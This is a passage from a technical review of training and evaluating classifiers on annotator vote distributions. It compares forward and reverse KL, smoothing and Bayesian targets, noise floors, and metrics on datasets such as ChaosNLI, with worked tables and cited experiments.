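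A label with no votes causes no difficulty for forward KL, because it contributes zero to the sum. The order of the arguments therefore matters even in an informal definition. Weerasooriya, Liu and Homan (2020), in *Neighborhood-based Pooling for Population-level Label Distribution Learning*, write an illustrative training loss with the model's prediction first, which makes it reverse KL. Two of their tasks have five possible answers and ten votes per tweet. For a softmax model, the loss is infinite on any tweet where at least one answer got no votes.

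Smoothing removes the infinity by adding a constant c to each vote count. Code that replaces zeros with a tiny number to avoid an error does nearly the same thing, so that number is a modelling choice even if the programmer didn't intend it as one.

### What reverse KL fits after smoothing

If label i has kᵢ votes, its smoothed target is

p̃ᵢ = (kᵢ + c)/(n + Kc)

Now consider many items that share the same p but have different votes by chance. The average reverse KL is

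Σ q log q − Σ q E[log p̃]

where E is the average over possible votes. This has the same form as the loss for several items that a model cannot tell apart, so the best prediction is again a normalized geometric mean:

q ∝ exp(E[log p̃])

Forward KL instead gives the ordinary average, E[p̃]. Items where the minority happened to get no votes pull the geometric mean down sharply, just as near-unanimous items do.

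Take p = (0.7, 0.3) and three votes per item. The minority gets 0, 1, 2 or 3 votes with probabilities 0.343, 0.441, 0.189 and 0.027. Substituting these into the formula and collecting terms gives the minority's log-odds under reverse KL:

log(q₂/q₁) = 0.316 log(c/(3 + c)) + 0.252 log((1 + c)/(2 + c))

For c = 1, this is −0.438 − 0.102 = −0.540, so the model gives the minority a probability of 0.37, compared with a true share of 0.30. The table shows the results for other constants and for ten votes per item, with the same true share.

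| Added to each count | Forward KL, 3 votes | Reverse KL, 3 votes | Forward KL, 10 votes | Reverse KL, 10 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 0.000001 | 0.30 | 0.007 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Under forward KL, a smaller smoothing constant brings the prediction closer to the truth, and no smoothing is best. Under reverse KL with three votes, every tenfold reduction in a small constant roughly halves the minority's predicted odds. A constant of one in a million makes a view held by 30% of people almost disappear from the prediction.

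Collecting more votes per item reduces this bias, but adding more items does not, because the bias remains in the average over infinitely many items. With ten votes per item, the minority gets none only 3% of the time, and with a hundred, reverse KL gives it 0.298 even when the constant is tiny.

Tuning the constant does not solve this in general, because the right value depends on the minority share, which is unknown and differs from item to item. With three votes per item, a constant of about 0.36 makes reverse KL give the correct 30% in this example. For a 10% minority, the right constant is about 0.19, and 0.36 would give 15%.

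### Bayesian targets

A more principled approach starts with a prior, a distribution over the possible values of p that is chosen before anyone votes. The usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, which has a parameter aᵢ for each label i. These parameters act like votes collected in advance. After each label i receives kᵢ votes, the updated distribution (the posterior) is a Dirichlet with parameters kᵢ + aᵢ. Setting every aᵢ to 1 gives the uniform prior, under which all label distributions are equally plausible.

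The best target for each direction is the q that minimizes its average KL over the posterior. For forward KL, that is the posterior mean, as *Bayes estimator for multinomial parameters and Bhattacharyya distances* (2016) notes. *Uniform Discrete Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal for Estimating Distributions* (2026) shows why in one line: the average loss is a constant plus the forward KL from the posterior mean to q. The target is

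qᵢ = (kᵢ + aᵢ)/(n + A)

where A is the sum of the prior parameters. This is exactly what smoothing by aᵢ produces.

For reverse KL, the average loss depends on the posterior average of log pᵢ, which for a Dirichlet is ψ(kᵢ + aᵢ) − ψ(n + A). Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. It is close to log x when x is large, but falls roughly as −1/x when x is near zero. The best target is

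qᵢ ∝ exp(ψ(kᵢ + aᵢ))

Brand (2017), in *RKL*, introduced the general version of this method, in which a Bayesian estimate minimizes average reverse KL.

For votes of (3, 0) and a uniform prior, forward KL gives the posterior mean, (0.80, 0.20). Reverse KL gives log-odds of ψ(4) − ψ(1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83, which correspond to probabilities of about (0.86, 0.14). The gap is modest here, but it grows quickly as the prior parameters get smaller.

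| Prior parameter per label | Forward KL target for the label with no votes | Reverse KL target for the same label |
|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 1 (uniform) | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 (Jeffreys) | 0.13 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.00001 |

The Jeffreys prior, which sets the parameter to 0.5 for each label, is a standard default. *Overall Objective Priors* (2015) recommends 1/K for each of K labels, which is also 0.5 when there are two. Komaki (2011), in *Asymptotically minimax Bayesian predictive densities for multinomial models*, derives 1 + 1/√6, or about 1.41, from a worst-case criterion. Moving from 0.5 to 1.41 roughly doubles the forward target but quadruples the reverse one. A sensible prior makes reverse KL usable with few votes, but the choice among sensible priors still affects it more than it affects forward KL.

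Reverse KL can even give the more accurate prediction. Consider many items with p = (0.7, 0.3), three votes each and a uniform prior. If the model has to make the same prediction for all of them, training on average posterior loss gives the minority label a probability of 0.38 under forward KL and 0.33 under reverse KL. The prior pulls both predictions towards an even split, but reverse KL also suppresses the minority label, which happens to cancel part of that error.

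Brand found a clearer advantage for reverse KL in the Neyman–Scott problem, which resembles annotation in having many groups with only a few observations each. Each group of measurements has its own unknown mean, and all groups share one unknown variance. As the number of groups grows, the reverse KL estimate converges to the true variance, while the forward KL estimate does not. With vague priors on the means and three measurements per group, forward KL overestimates the variance by a third because it includes the uncertainty about each group's mean. Including that uncertainty is correct when predicting a group's next measurement, but it biases the variance estimate. The proof concerns normally distributed measurements and does not carry over to votes, where the estimate is still 0.33 instead of 0.30.

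### How accurately one item's votes determine p

Forward KL is also an established way to judge estimates of p that don't come from a neural network. An estimation rule takes one item's votes and returns a distribution to use as q. The minimax risk is the smallest worst-case average KL(p‖q) that any rule can achieve.

Raw vote shares guarantee no finite bound on KL(p‖p̂), because if a label that some people would choose gets no votes, p̂ gives it zero probability and the divergence is infinite. Mourtada (2025), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, describes such estimates as "overly sharp". With the arguments swapped, KL(p̂‖p) is always finite, because a label that nobody would choose cannot get votes. Raw vote shares are therefore a sound target for fitting a model with forward KL, but a poor final prediction when judged by forward KL.

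Adding a constant to each count solves the problem. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven, 2025) reviews the main results. The minimax risk is (K − 1)/(2n), plus a term that becomes negligible as n grows. Varying the added constant with the vote count achieves this risk, as *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) also explains. Laplace's simpler rule of adding one to every count has a risk of at most (K − 1)/n.

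*How to Achieve Minimax Expected Kullback-Leibler Distance from an Unknown Finite Distribution* gives the exact worst-case average forward KL for the add-one rule, log(1 + (K − 1)/(n + 1)), which occurs when everyone agrees. For example, if p = (1, 0, 0), so all three annotators choose the first label, the rule still gives a third of the probability to labels that nobody would choose. The table shows the average forward KL for three labels.

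| Votes per item | (K − 1)/2n | Add-one, worst case | Add-one, p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

When p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), predicting one third for each label gives a forward KL of 0.20. Estimating p from three votes with the add-one rule reduces this to 0.12 on average, so even a few votes give useful information about a single item. The figures from (K − 1)/2n are only approximate at three or five votes, because the formula assumes a large sample.

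The theory does not give a single constant. Komaki showed that the Jeffreys prior falls short of the minimax standard when some labels are rare. Mourtada showed that the constant should be the larger of 1 and log(1/δ)/K when the goal is to bound the error with probability 1 − δ instead of on average. Orlitsky and Suresh, in *Competitive Distribution Estimation*, point out that rules of this kind are nearly minimax but often perform poorly in practice. They studied distributions over very many outcomes, but their warning applies to annotation too, because a rule that minimizes the worst-case error may not be the best for a typical dataset.

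Another reason not to apply these constants directly to training targets is that minimax theory treats each item in isolation, whereas a classifier combines evidence from many similar items. Add-one smoothing improves the estimate for an item with three votes, but a classifier trained on these smoothed targets with forward KL learns 0.38 for a 30% minority, instead of the 0.30 it would learn from raw vote shares. Smoothing the targets for forward KL helps only if the classifier would otherwise overfit individual items.

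### When a model memorizes its votes

Forward KL is unbiased when the model's predictions do not yet depend on the votes it is being trained on. After the first epoch they do, because the model has already trained on those votes. A flexible network that keeps training on the same targets will eventually reproduce p̂ for each training item, including the zeros for labels that received no votes. With three votes per item and p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), 89% of items have at least one such label. As the network's probability for a missing label approaches zero, its forward KL from the true distribution grows without limit, even while the training loss keeps falling.

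When an item has only a few labels, the noise in its gradient can be larger than the true gradient. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh give the covariance of the gradient for one sampled label as Diag(p) − ppᵀ, and averaging n independent votes divides it by n. For p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and three votes, the typical size of the noise is 0.42. If the model predicts (0.80, 0.19, 0.01), the true gradient has a length of only 0.25. Averaging over a hundred such items reduces the noise to 0.04, so a model can recover p if it learns what the items have in common, but not if it learns each item separately.

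Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also varied how long each sampled label stayed fixed during 200 epochs of training. The expected label was the same in every condition, so any difference between conditions had to come from fitting particular sampled labels.

| Epochs before a new label was drawn | Cross-entropy on held-out images |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.503 |
| 5 | 0.546 |
| 10 | 0.605 |
| 50 | 0.669 |

Because labels were redrawn only every 50 epochs, the network was trained on just four sampled labels per image and had time to fit each one. The steady deterioration in all five runs is good evidence that unbiased targets do not prevent memorization.

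Another experiment used only 5 to 50 votes per image. Training on individual votes one at a time gave better results than training on soft labels, for example 0.565 against 0.586 with five votes (lower is better). Both methods have the same expected loss, so the random variation in individual votes may itself discourage memorization. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each setting had only five runs, and the soft-label score worsened when the number of votes rose from 25 to 50.

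#### Early stopping

The simplest protection is to stop training before the model fits the noise. Researchers usually monitor the loss on held-out items and keep the version of the model where it is lowest. Forward cross-entropy works for this even when held-out items have few votes, because its average differs from the loss against p only by sampling noise that does not favor any version.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used this procedure when fine-tuning a language model with forward KL on about 2,200 ChaosNLI items. Kohli varied the number of votes per item from 3 to 100 and measured forward KL from the full hundred-vote distribution on other items. Ten votes per item gave 87–95% of the improvement over majority labels that a hundred votes did. Matching which items people disagreed about took between 20 and 50 votes per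 item. The ten-vote result suggests that noise in individual targets largely averages out when training is as short as the five epochs used here.

Singh and colleagues report that models trained on soft labels could train longer without overfitting than models trained on majority labels. Soft labels still contain sampling noise, so they delay overfitting but don't prevent it.

#### Shrinkage

Shrinkage moves each item's vote shares towards a common distribution m, such as the average for the dataset:

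target = (n p̂ + A m)/(n + A)

The constant A determines how many votes the common distribution is worth. If m = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and A = 3, votes of (3, 0, 0) become (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). With the same A and a uniform m, this is add-one smoothing, which gives (0.67, 0.17, 0.17). When every item has the same number of votes, shrinking towards the dataset average leaves the overall share of each label unchanged. But it makes items look more alike than they are, so A should be small when items differ a lot.

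Shrinking towards a uniform distribution has a more obvious drawback. Kohli compared soft labels with label smoothing, which takes some probability from the majority label and spreads it evenly over all labels. With half the probability spread this way, forward KL on the most disputed third of the items was 0.143, slightly better than the 0.167 from soft labels. On the clearest third it was 0.265, more than twice the 0.121 from soft labels. Zhang, Gong and Choi noticed that smoothing predictions evenly also overstates how much people split between entailment and contradiction, which they rarely do. The smaller of those two shares averaged 0.03 in the human votes but 0.06 after smoothing.

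#### Pooling similar items

Pooling combines the votes of items that probably have similar label distributions. Weerasooriya and colleagues tested two versions. One assigns items to clusters and gives every item in a cluster the same combined distribution. The other pools each item with its own neighbourhood, which is all the items whose vote shares lie within a chosen distance of its own.

Both versions measure similarity from the same noisy votes that pooling is meant to improve. If the radius is very small, an item with five votes to none joins only other unanimous items, so the pool stays unanimous however large it gets. A larger radius brings in items with some dissent, but also items that people see quite differently. Similarity in the text or image provides independent evidence. A classifier trained on forward KL already uses this evidence, because it tends to make similar predictions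 for similar inputs.

With reverse KL, votes must be pooled across items before computing the loss. A hundred items with p = (0.7, 0.3) and three votes each have about 90 minority votes out of 300. Adding one to each combined count gives a minority target of 91/302, or 0.30, and adding a millionth also gives 0.30. If reverse KL uses a separate target for each item instead, the model's prediction for the minority label is 0.37 when one is added to each count and 0.007 when a millionth is added.

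## How few labels distort the score of a fitted model

Test items often have as few votes as training items, so sampling noise also distorts the score of a fitted model. Under forward KL, the noise adds the same amount, on average, to every model's score, so the expected ranking of models stays correct. Under reverse KL, the amount depends on the model, so the smoothing constant can determine which model scores better.

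### The noise floor

The score that matters is KL(p‖q), but researchers can compute only KL(p̂‖q), which equals the cross-entropy −Σ p̂ log q minus H(p̂). Over repeated samples of n annotators, the cross-entropy averages to −Σ p log q, or KL(p‖q) + H(p), so

E[KL(p̂‖q)] = KL(p‖q) + H(p) − E[H(p̂)]

The difference H(p) − E[H(p̂)] is the noise floor, the score that even a perfect model would get on average. It equals the average KL(p̂‖p) in Nielsen's identity and does not depend on q. It is positive unless everyone agrees, because a few votes tend to be more unanimous than the population.

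For p = (0.7, 0.3), the entropy is 0.611. Three votes are unanimous 37% of the time, with an entropy of zero, and otherwise split two to one, with an entropy of 0.637. Their average entropy is 0.63 × 0.637 = 0.401. Subtracting this from 0.611 gives a floor of 0.21.

A common approximation to the floor is (K − 1)/2n. It comes from approximating KL as ½ Σ (p̂ − p)²/p and replacing each squared error with its average, p(1 − p)/n. The approximation of KL is accurate only when the vote shares p̂ are close to p.

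| Votes per item | (K − 1)/2n, two labels | Floor for (0.7, 0.3) | Floor for (0.98, 0.02) | (K − 1)/2n, three labels | Floor for (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.210 | 0.061 | 0.333 | 0.367 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.049 | 0.200 | 0.227 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.055 | 0.036 | 0.100 | 0.113 |
| 100 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0057 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

With three votes, the approximation is too low for the 70/30 split and almost three times too high for the 98/2 split. At 98/2, 94% of items get three identical votes, and for those items the KL from p is only 0.02.

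The floor makes improvements look smaller in percentage terms. If a new model halves the true forward KL from 0.10 to 0.05, its score against three votes falls by only 16%, from 0.31 to 0.26. The floor also makes scores hard to compare across datasets with different numbers of votes per item. On items split 70/30, a score of 0.25 against three votes indicates a better model than a score of 0.15 against a hundred.

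The ranking is correct only on average. Suppose one model predicts the true distribution, (0.7, 0.3), and another predicts (0.9, 0.1). The overconfident model scores better on any item where all three votes go to the majority label, which happens 34% of the time. Over a test set of 20 such items, it still scores better about 3% of the time, and this error becomes rarer with more items. Kohli checked a similar case on real votes by training on 80 of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators and scoring against the other 20. Having fewer votes to score against raises the floor from about 0.01 to 0.05, but all of Kohli's conclusions held.

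#### Subtracting the floor

The floor is the amount by which the entropy of the votes underestimates H(p), the entropy of the population. Subtracting it would give the true KL, but H(p) is unknown because p is unknown. No formula based on a fixed number of votes can correct this underestimate without bias, because the average of any such formula is a polynomial in p and entropy is not.

The choice of correction can greatly change the result. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) compares several corrections on GoEmotions, a set of texts with about 3.4 annotators each. With emotions grouped into seven classes, the estimated lowest possible error rate ranged from 0.258 to 0.391. Estimates of the share of a classifier's error that no model could remove ranged from 0.38 to 1.03, although a share above 1 is impossible.

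Squared error avoids this difficulty. Its average against n votes is

E[Σ (p̂ − q)²] = Σ (p − q)² + (1 − Σ p²)/n

and (1 − Σ p̂²)/(n − 1) estimates the last term without bias from as few as two votes. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use the same correction to estimate how often two people would give the same answer, by counting only pairs of different respondents.

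### Why reverse KL can rank models wrongly

Reverse KL needs a smoothed target p̃, since it is infinite when a label has no votes. Its average is

E[KL(q‖p̃)] = KL(q‖p) + Σ q (log p − E[log p̃])

In reverse KL, the extra term is weighted by q, so its size depends on the model. If the smoothing constant is small, E[log p̃] is far below log p for minority labels, which penalizes a model in proportion to the probability it gives them.

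The table shows average scores for the two models above, with p = (0.7, 0.3).

| Score | Perfect model, (0.7, 0.3) | Overconfident model, (0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL from p | 0 | 0.154 |
| Forward KL, three votes, no smoothing | 0.210 | 0.364 |
| Reverse KL from p | 0 | 0.116 |
| Reverse KL, three votes, 1 added to each count | 0.070 | 0.247 |
| Reverse KL, three votes, 0.5 added | 0.107 | 0.244 |
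| Reverse KL, three votes, 0.01 added | 0.524 | 0.414 |
| Reverse KL, three votes, 0.000001 added | 1.645 | 0.953 |

Forward KL keeps the gap between the models at 0.154, but reverse KL ranks the overconfident model first once the constant drops below about 0.06. A larger test set makes this wrong ranking more certain, because these scores are averages over all possible votes.

### ChaosNLI and its human baseline

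ChaosNLI is a useful reference because its hundred votes per item lower the floor to about 0.01 for three labels. Nie and colleagues collected 464,500 labels for the SNLI and MNLI items and for 1,532 items from αNLI, a task in which annotators choose which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of events. Annotators first had to pass a test of five easy items. About one in ten later items was a hidden check with a known answer, and the researchers blocked anyone whose accuracy on these checks fell below 75%.

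To estimate how closely two groups of people match, Nie and colleagues asked new annotators for another hundred labels per item on 200 items from each part of the dataset. They compared the two sets of labels using forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. That divergence is the average of each distribution's KL from their midpoint.

Even if both groups come from the same population, their vote shares differ by chance. Both sets of shares are noisy, so the expected KL between them is about twice the floor, or (K − 1)/n. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is about a quarter of the KL when the differences are small, which gives the expected distances in the last column.

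| Part | Labels | KL between groups | KL expected by chance | Jensen–Shannon distance between groups | Distance expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| αNLI | 2 | 0.037 | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0.040 |
| SNLI | 3 | 0.041 | 0.020 | 0.061 | 0.063 |
| MNLI | 3 | 0.038 | 0.020 | 0.070 | 0.063 |

The KL figures are two to four times the values expected by chance, while the Jensen–Shannon distances are close to their chance values. If the two groups held different views, both measures should exceed chance. Rare labels are a more likely cause of the high KL. Even a group of 100 people can miss a label that 2% of people choose. If the other group gave that label any votes, KL is infinite unless the zero is replaced with a small number. Using 10⁻¹⁰ adds about 0.05 to the expected KL for such an item, while using 0.001 adds about 0.009. There may still be a small real difference between the groups,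 because the chance values are too high for items where one label is almost never chosen.

A model can also score better than the human baseline. A model that predicted p exactly would score about 0.005 on αNLI and 0.01 on the other two parts, well below the baseline's 0.04, because only one of the two distributions being compared would be noisy. *Distributed NLI* (Zhou, Nie and Bansal, 2021) treats the baseline as an estimated upper bound on performance. The best KL scores in the paper were 0.16 to 0.19, more than fifteen times the score of an exact prediction, so nearly all of the remaining error came from the models.

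### Zeros in the prediction

Forward KL becomes infinite if the prediction assigns zero probability to a label that someone chose. A softmax never outputs zero, but raw vote shares and rounded model probabilities can be zero.

In *Seeing the Big through the Small*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) scored several simple predictions against ChaosNLI's hundred votes on each of 341 items, including the vote shares of the five original MNLI annotators and of the four experts who labelled the items for VariErr NLI. The table also includes total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions.

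| Prediction | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon distance | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third for each label | 0.364 | 0.307 | 0.350 |
| Five MNLI annotators | 1.242 | 0.281 | 0.295 |
| Four VariErr annotators | 3.604 | 0.282 | 0.296 |
| Single MNLI label | 9.288 | 0.422 | 0.435 |

KL ranks a guess made with no information above the labels of four experts, while the other two measures rank the experts higher. On average, 43.5% of the votes went to labels with zero predicted probability, so the single-label score of 9.288 is consistent with replacing zeros with about 10⁻¹⁰. Replacing them with 0.001 would have given a score of about 2.3. The size of such a score therefore depends more on the replacement value than on the annotators.

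One safeguard is to repeat the calculation with different substitutes for zero. Skobelev and colleagues did this for language models fine-tuned on survey answers. They had stored the models' probabilities to six decimal places, which turned some into zero. They raised every probability below 10⁻⁷ to that value, rescaled the probabilities to sum to one, and then repeated the test with 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸. Fine-tuning reduced the median forward KL in all twelve combinations of model and survey at all three values.

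The test supports the direction of the change but not its exact size, which depends on the value substituted for zero probabilities. If 10% of people chose an answer whose stored probability was zero, each tenfold change in that value shifts the item's KL by 0.23. The procedure replaces zeros only in the prediction, so it would not help with reverse KL, where the problem is answers with no votes.

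### Measures that stay finite

Jensen–Shannon divergence and total variation have fixed upper limits and don't require replacing zero probabilities, which can change how bad an overconfident model looks. On αNLI, Nie and colleagues found that the language model BERT-base had a KL of 3.80, compared with 0.41 for an even guess, but the two had almost the same Jensen–Shannon distance, about 0.321. When Zhou and colleagues used human votes to adjust the confidence of a model's predictions, using 10 items instead of 100 worsened KL on αNLI from 0.162 to 0.197 but improved the Jensen–Shannon distance from 0.166 to 0.157.

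A finite score can still favor the wrong prediction. *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models* calls a divergence k-proper if predicting the true distribution gives the best expected score when k observations stand in for that distribution. The derivation of the noise floor proves that forward KL is k-proper for any number of votes k. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that KL is the only f-divergence that corresponds to a proper scoring rule. Total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence are also f-divergences, so they do not correspond to one.

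For two labels, total variation is the absolute error in one label's share, so predicting the median vote share gives the lowest average score. If 20% of people hold a minority view, there is a 51% chance that none of three votes will be for it, so the median is zero. A model that predicts 0% then scores 0.200 on average, slightly better than the 0.205 for a model that predicts the correct 20%. With one vote per item, the model that predicts 0% scores 0.20 and the one that predicts 20% scores 0.32.

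Jensen–Shannon divergence has a milder version of this bias. For p = (0.7, 0.3), the best-scoring prediction gives the minority label a probability of about 0.26 with three votes per item and 0.18 with one.

Total variation also has a noise floor, which differs for each prediction. In Skobelev and colleagues' study, the fine-tuned models had a median total variation of 0.057 to 0.109 from groups with at least 60 answers per question. The median was 0.187 to 0.282 for respondents held out of training and model selection, with as few as five answers per question. A perfect model would average 0.19 against five answers to an evenly split yes-or-no question, so small samples could account for much of the increase. Some of it may be overfitting, since the larger groups included people whose answers the models had trained on.

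On an ordered scale, the Wasserstein distance measures how much probability must move and how far. For ratings one step apart, it is the sum of the absolute differences between the cumulative shares (the share of ratings at or below each point). It handles zeros well, and when the answer is 1, it penalizes a rating of 2 less than a rating of 5. But it also favors medians. If the ratings are polarized as (0.45, 0.04, 0.02, 0.04, 0.45) and each item has one vote, the best prediction puts all the probability on the middle rating, which only 2% of people chose. With three votes, it still puts a third there. Squaring the differences between cumulative shares removes the bias, as squared error does for unordered labels.

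With a hundred votes these biases are small, so Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) could reasonably use Jensen–Shannon divergence on ChaosNLI in *Lost in Inference*. They found that Llama 3.1 and Mistral models matched the votes more closely than the models Nie and colleagues had tested, but much less closely than two groups of people matched each other.

### Testing metrics against lawyers' preferences

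Kurniawan and colleagues asked which metrics agree with human judgments of a model's output. They used a private collection of legal problems that practising lawyers had sorted into 33 areas of law, with several areas allowed per problem. Eighteen lawyers compared predictions from pairs of models trained by different methods and either picked the more accurate one or answered "both" or "neither". Kurniawan and colleagues used about 1,200 of these judgments to score 13 training methods, and correlated the scores with six metrics. The hard metrics among the six first convert vote shares and predictions into yes-or-no labels, while the soft ones use the shares directly.

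| Metric | Correlation with lawyers, RoBERTa | Correlation with lawyers, LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Soft micro F1 | 0.804 | 0.343 |
| Hard micro F1 | 0.787 | 0.002 |
| Hard macro F1 | 0.774 | 0.087 |
| Soft macro F1 | 0.753 | 0.213 |
| One minus Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.674 | 0.539 |
| Entropy correlation | 0.339 | 0.125 |

Soft micro F1 measures the overlap between human shares p and predicted shares q as 2 Σ min(p, q) / Σ (p + q), where both sums run over all items and labels. Macro F1 instead computes a score for each label and averages them. Entropy correlation measures whether the model is more uncertain on items where people disagree more.

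Kurniawan and colleagues recommend reporting both soft micro F1 and the Jensen–Shannon metric, and focusing on soft micro F1 when readers need a score they can interpret. When each item has one label, soft micro F1 is the share of the human distribution that the model predicts correctly. If the true split is (0.5, 0.5) and the model predicts (0.2, 0.8), soft micro F1 is 0.7, while the Jensen–Shannon metric is 0.93, which makes a poor prediction look nearly perfect.

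This clarity supports soft micro F1 more strongly than the lawyers' preferences do. None of the correlations for LLaMA, the larger model, was statistically significant, and for RoBERTa the hard version did almost as well. The lawyers also judged accuracy rather than how well a model reproduces disagreement. Kurniawan and colleagues left out KL and cross-entropy because they expected both to correlate closely with metrics already in the test, so the results don't show how well KL would have matched the lawyers' judgments.

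For single-label tasks, soft micro F1 equals one minus total variation, so it has the same bias when each item has few votes. ArMIS, an Arabic misogyny dataset in the wider comparison, has two labels and three annotations per item. On such data, a model gets the best expected score by assigning no probability to any view held by fewer than about 20% of people.

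## Experiments that train classifiers on annotators' labels

Few experiments have trained classifiers with both forward and reverse KL on labels from people who disagreed. Fornaciari and colleagues ran the best-known comparison in 2021, and reverse KL did slightly better. However, they measured only how often the model chose the correct label, not how closely it matched the annotators' distribution. Most other classifier experiments give good evidence that forward KL works, because they compare it with majority labels, smoothed labels or other losses, but they do not test reverse KL.

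### Both directions on tagging and stemming

Fornaciari and colleagues gave each network two outputs that shared most of their layers. One output predicted the correct label and the other the soft label, and the training loss was the sum of the two losses. They scored only the correct-label output, but learning to predict soft labels can improve that output by improving the shared layers.

Fornaciari and colleagues used two tasks. In part-of-speech tagging, the network labels each word of a tweet as a noun, a verb and so on, and 177 annotators supplied at least five labels per word. In stemming, the network predicts whether a proposed stem belongs to a word, and 26 annotators supplied at least four labels per item. In a second round, they trained the first output on majority votes instead of reference labels, but still tested it on the reference labels. The table gives accuracy in percent,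 averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Labels for the main output | No soft labels | Forward KL | Cross-entropy | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, cross-validation | Reference | 85.73 | 86.62 | 86.76 | 86.55 |
| Tagging, separate test set | Reference | 85.84 | 85.93 | 86.27 | 86.29 |
| Stemming | Reference | 73.59 | 75.63 | 75.26 | 77.09 |
| Tagging, cross-validation | Majority vote | 75.22 | 75.82 | 75.99 | 76.00 |
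| Tagging, separate test set | Majority vote | 77.81 | 78.61 | 78.49 | 79.16 |
| Stemming | Majority vote | 71.34 | 73.17 | 74.41 | 77.47 |

Reverse KL had the highest accuracy of the three losses in five of the six conditions, but Fornaciari and colleagues report that the differences are not significant. By F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, reverse KL was best in three conditions and cross-entropy in the other three.

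Comparing the forward KL and cross-entropy columns gives a rough idea of the noise, because the two losses have the same gradient and any gap between their results should come from random variation or details of the code. On tagging, that gap is between 0.12 and 0.34 points. Reverse KL beats forward KL on tagging by at most 0.55 points, and in three of the four tagging rows it is behind cross-entropy or ahead by no more than 0.02. The tagging results therefore give no reason to prefer either direction of KL.

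Reverse KL's advantage on stemming is harder to dismiss. Its accuracy was 1.46 points higher than forward KL's with reference labels and 4.30 points higher with majority votes, several times the gap between forward KL and cross-entropy. But with majority votes, the F1 scores were almost equal, at 57.85 for reverse KL and 57.75 for forward KL, and both were below the 58.85 of the network without soft labels. Reverse KL may have shifted predictions towards the more common answer, which can raise accuracy without improving F1.

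Fornaciari and colleagues expected reverse KL to do better because it encourages a narrow distribution. They explain that the model will try to put probability everywhere the annotators did, to avoid a strong penalty. However, that behaviour describes forward KL and would lead to wider predictions. Their formulas are correct, so the columns are probably labelled correctly too, but the results do not confirm the mechanism they describe.

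Their error analysis suggests a simpler benefit, that soft labels may have helped mainly by indicating which answer most annotators favored. They compared the items that only the two-output network got right with those that only the ordinary network got right. Annotators agreed slightly more on the first group, although the difference was significant only for cross-entropy on tagging and reverse KL on stemming. Knowing the favored answer helps a network predict one correct label, which is a different task from reproducing a 60/40 split.

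### Targets that were not vote shares

Fornaciari and colleagues trained the networks in this comparison on a softmax of the annotations, rather than on p̂, to keep every target above zero. They did not specify whether they applied the softmax to vote counts or proportions, and the choice makes a large difference to the targets even with two labels and five votes.

| Votes | Share for the leading label | Softmax of counts | Softmax of proportions |
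|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 5 to 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.73 |

The distortion from proportions is worse when there are more labels. With 17 possible tags, a 4 to 1 split gives the leading tag a target of 0.76 from counts but only 0.12 from proportions, because each of the 15 tags with no votes also gets a share.

Counts are the more likely choice, because *A Case for Soft Loss Functions* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study by an overlapping team, applied the softmax to raw counts. It trained only with cross-entropy and compared these targets with plain vote shares. The softmax raised tagging accuracy from 78.99% to 80.03% but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty votes per image, from 66.64% to 65.50%. With that many votes, the softmax of counts nearly erases disagreement, so a 30 to 20 split gives the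 majority label a probability of 0.99995. On tagging, the choice of target changed accuracy by about one point, more than any difference between forward and reverse KL.

The softmax affects forward and reverse KL differently. Suppose a model cannot tell apart many items on which people split 70/30, each with five votes. With targets made from counts, the best single prediction for the majority label is 0.77 under forward KL and 0.88 under reverse KL. Reverse KL averages the targets' log-odds, and the softmax makes each target's log-odds equal to the difference in votes. That difference averages 3.5 − 1.5 = 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. With targets made from proportions, both directions give about 0.60.

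None of these predictions is the correct 0.70. If the softmax used counts, reverse KL pushed the second output further towards the majority label than forward KL did. This could explain some of reverse KL's advantage on stemming, but it would also mean that the output matched the annotators' distribution less closely.

### A later comparison with almost no difference

*Solving Label Variation in Scientific Information Extraction via Multi-Task Learning* repeated the comparison in 2023 on a different problem, identifying how two terms in a sentence are related. Two research teams had annotated many of the same scientific abstracts under different guidelines and often disagreed about these relations. The model had one output for each team's annotations, and each output had an auxiliary soft-label loss.

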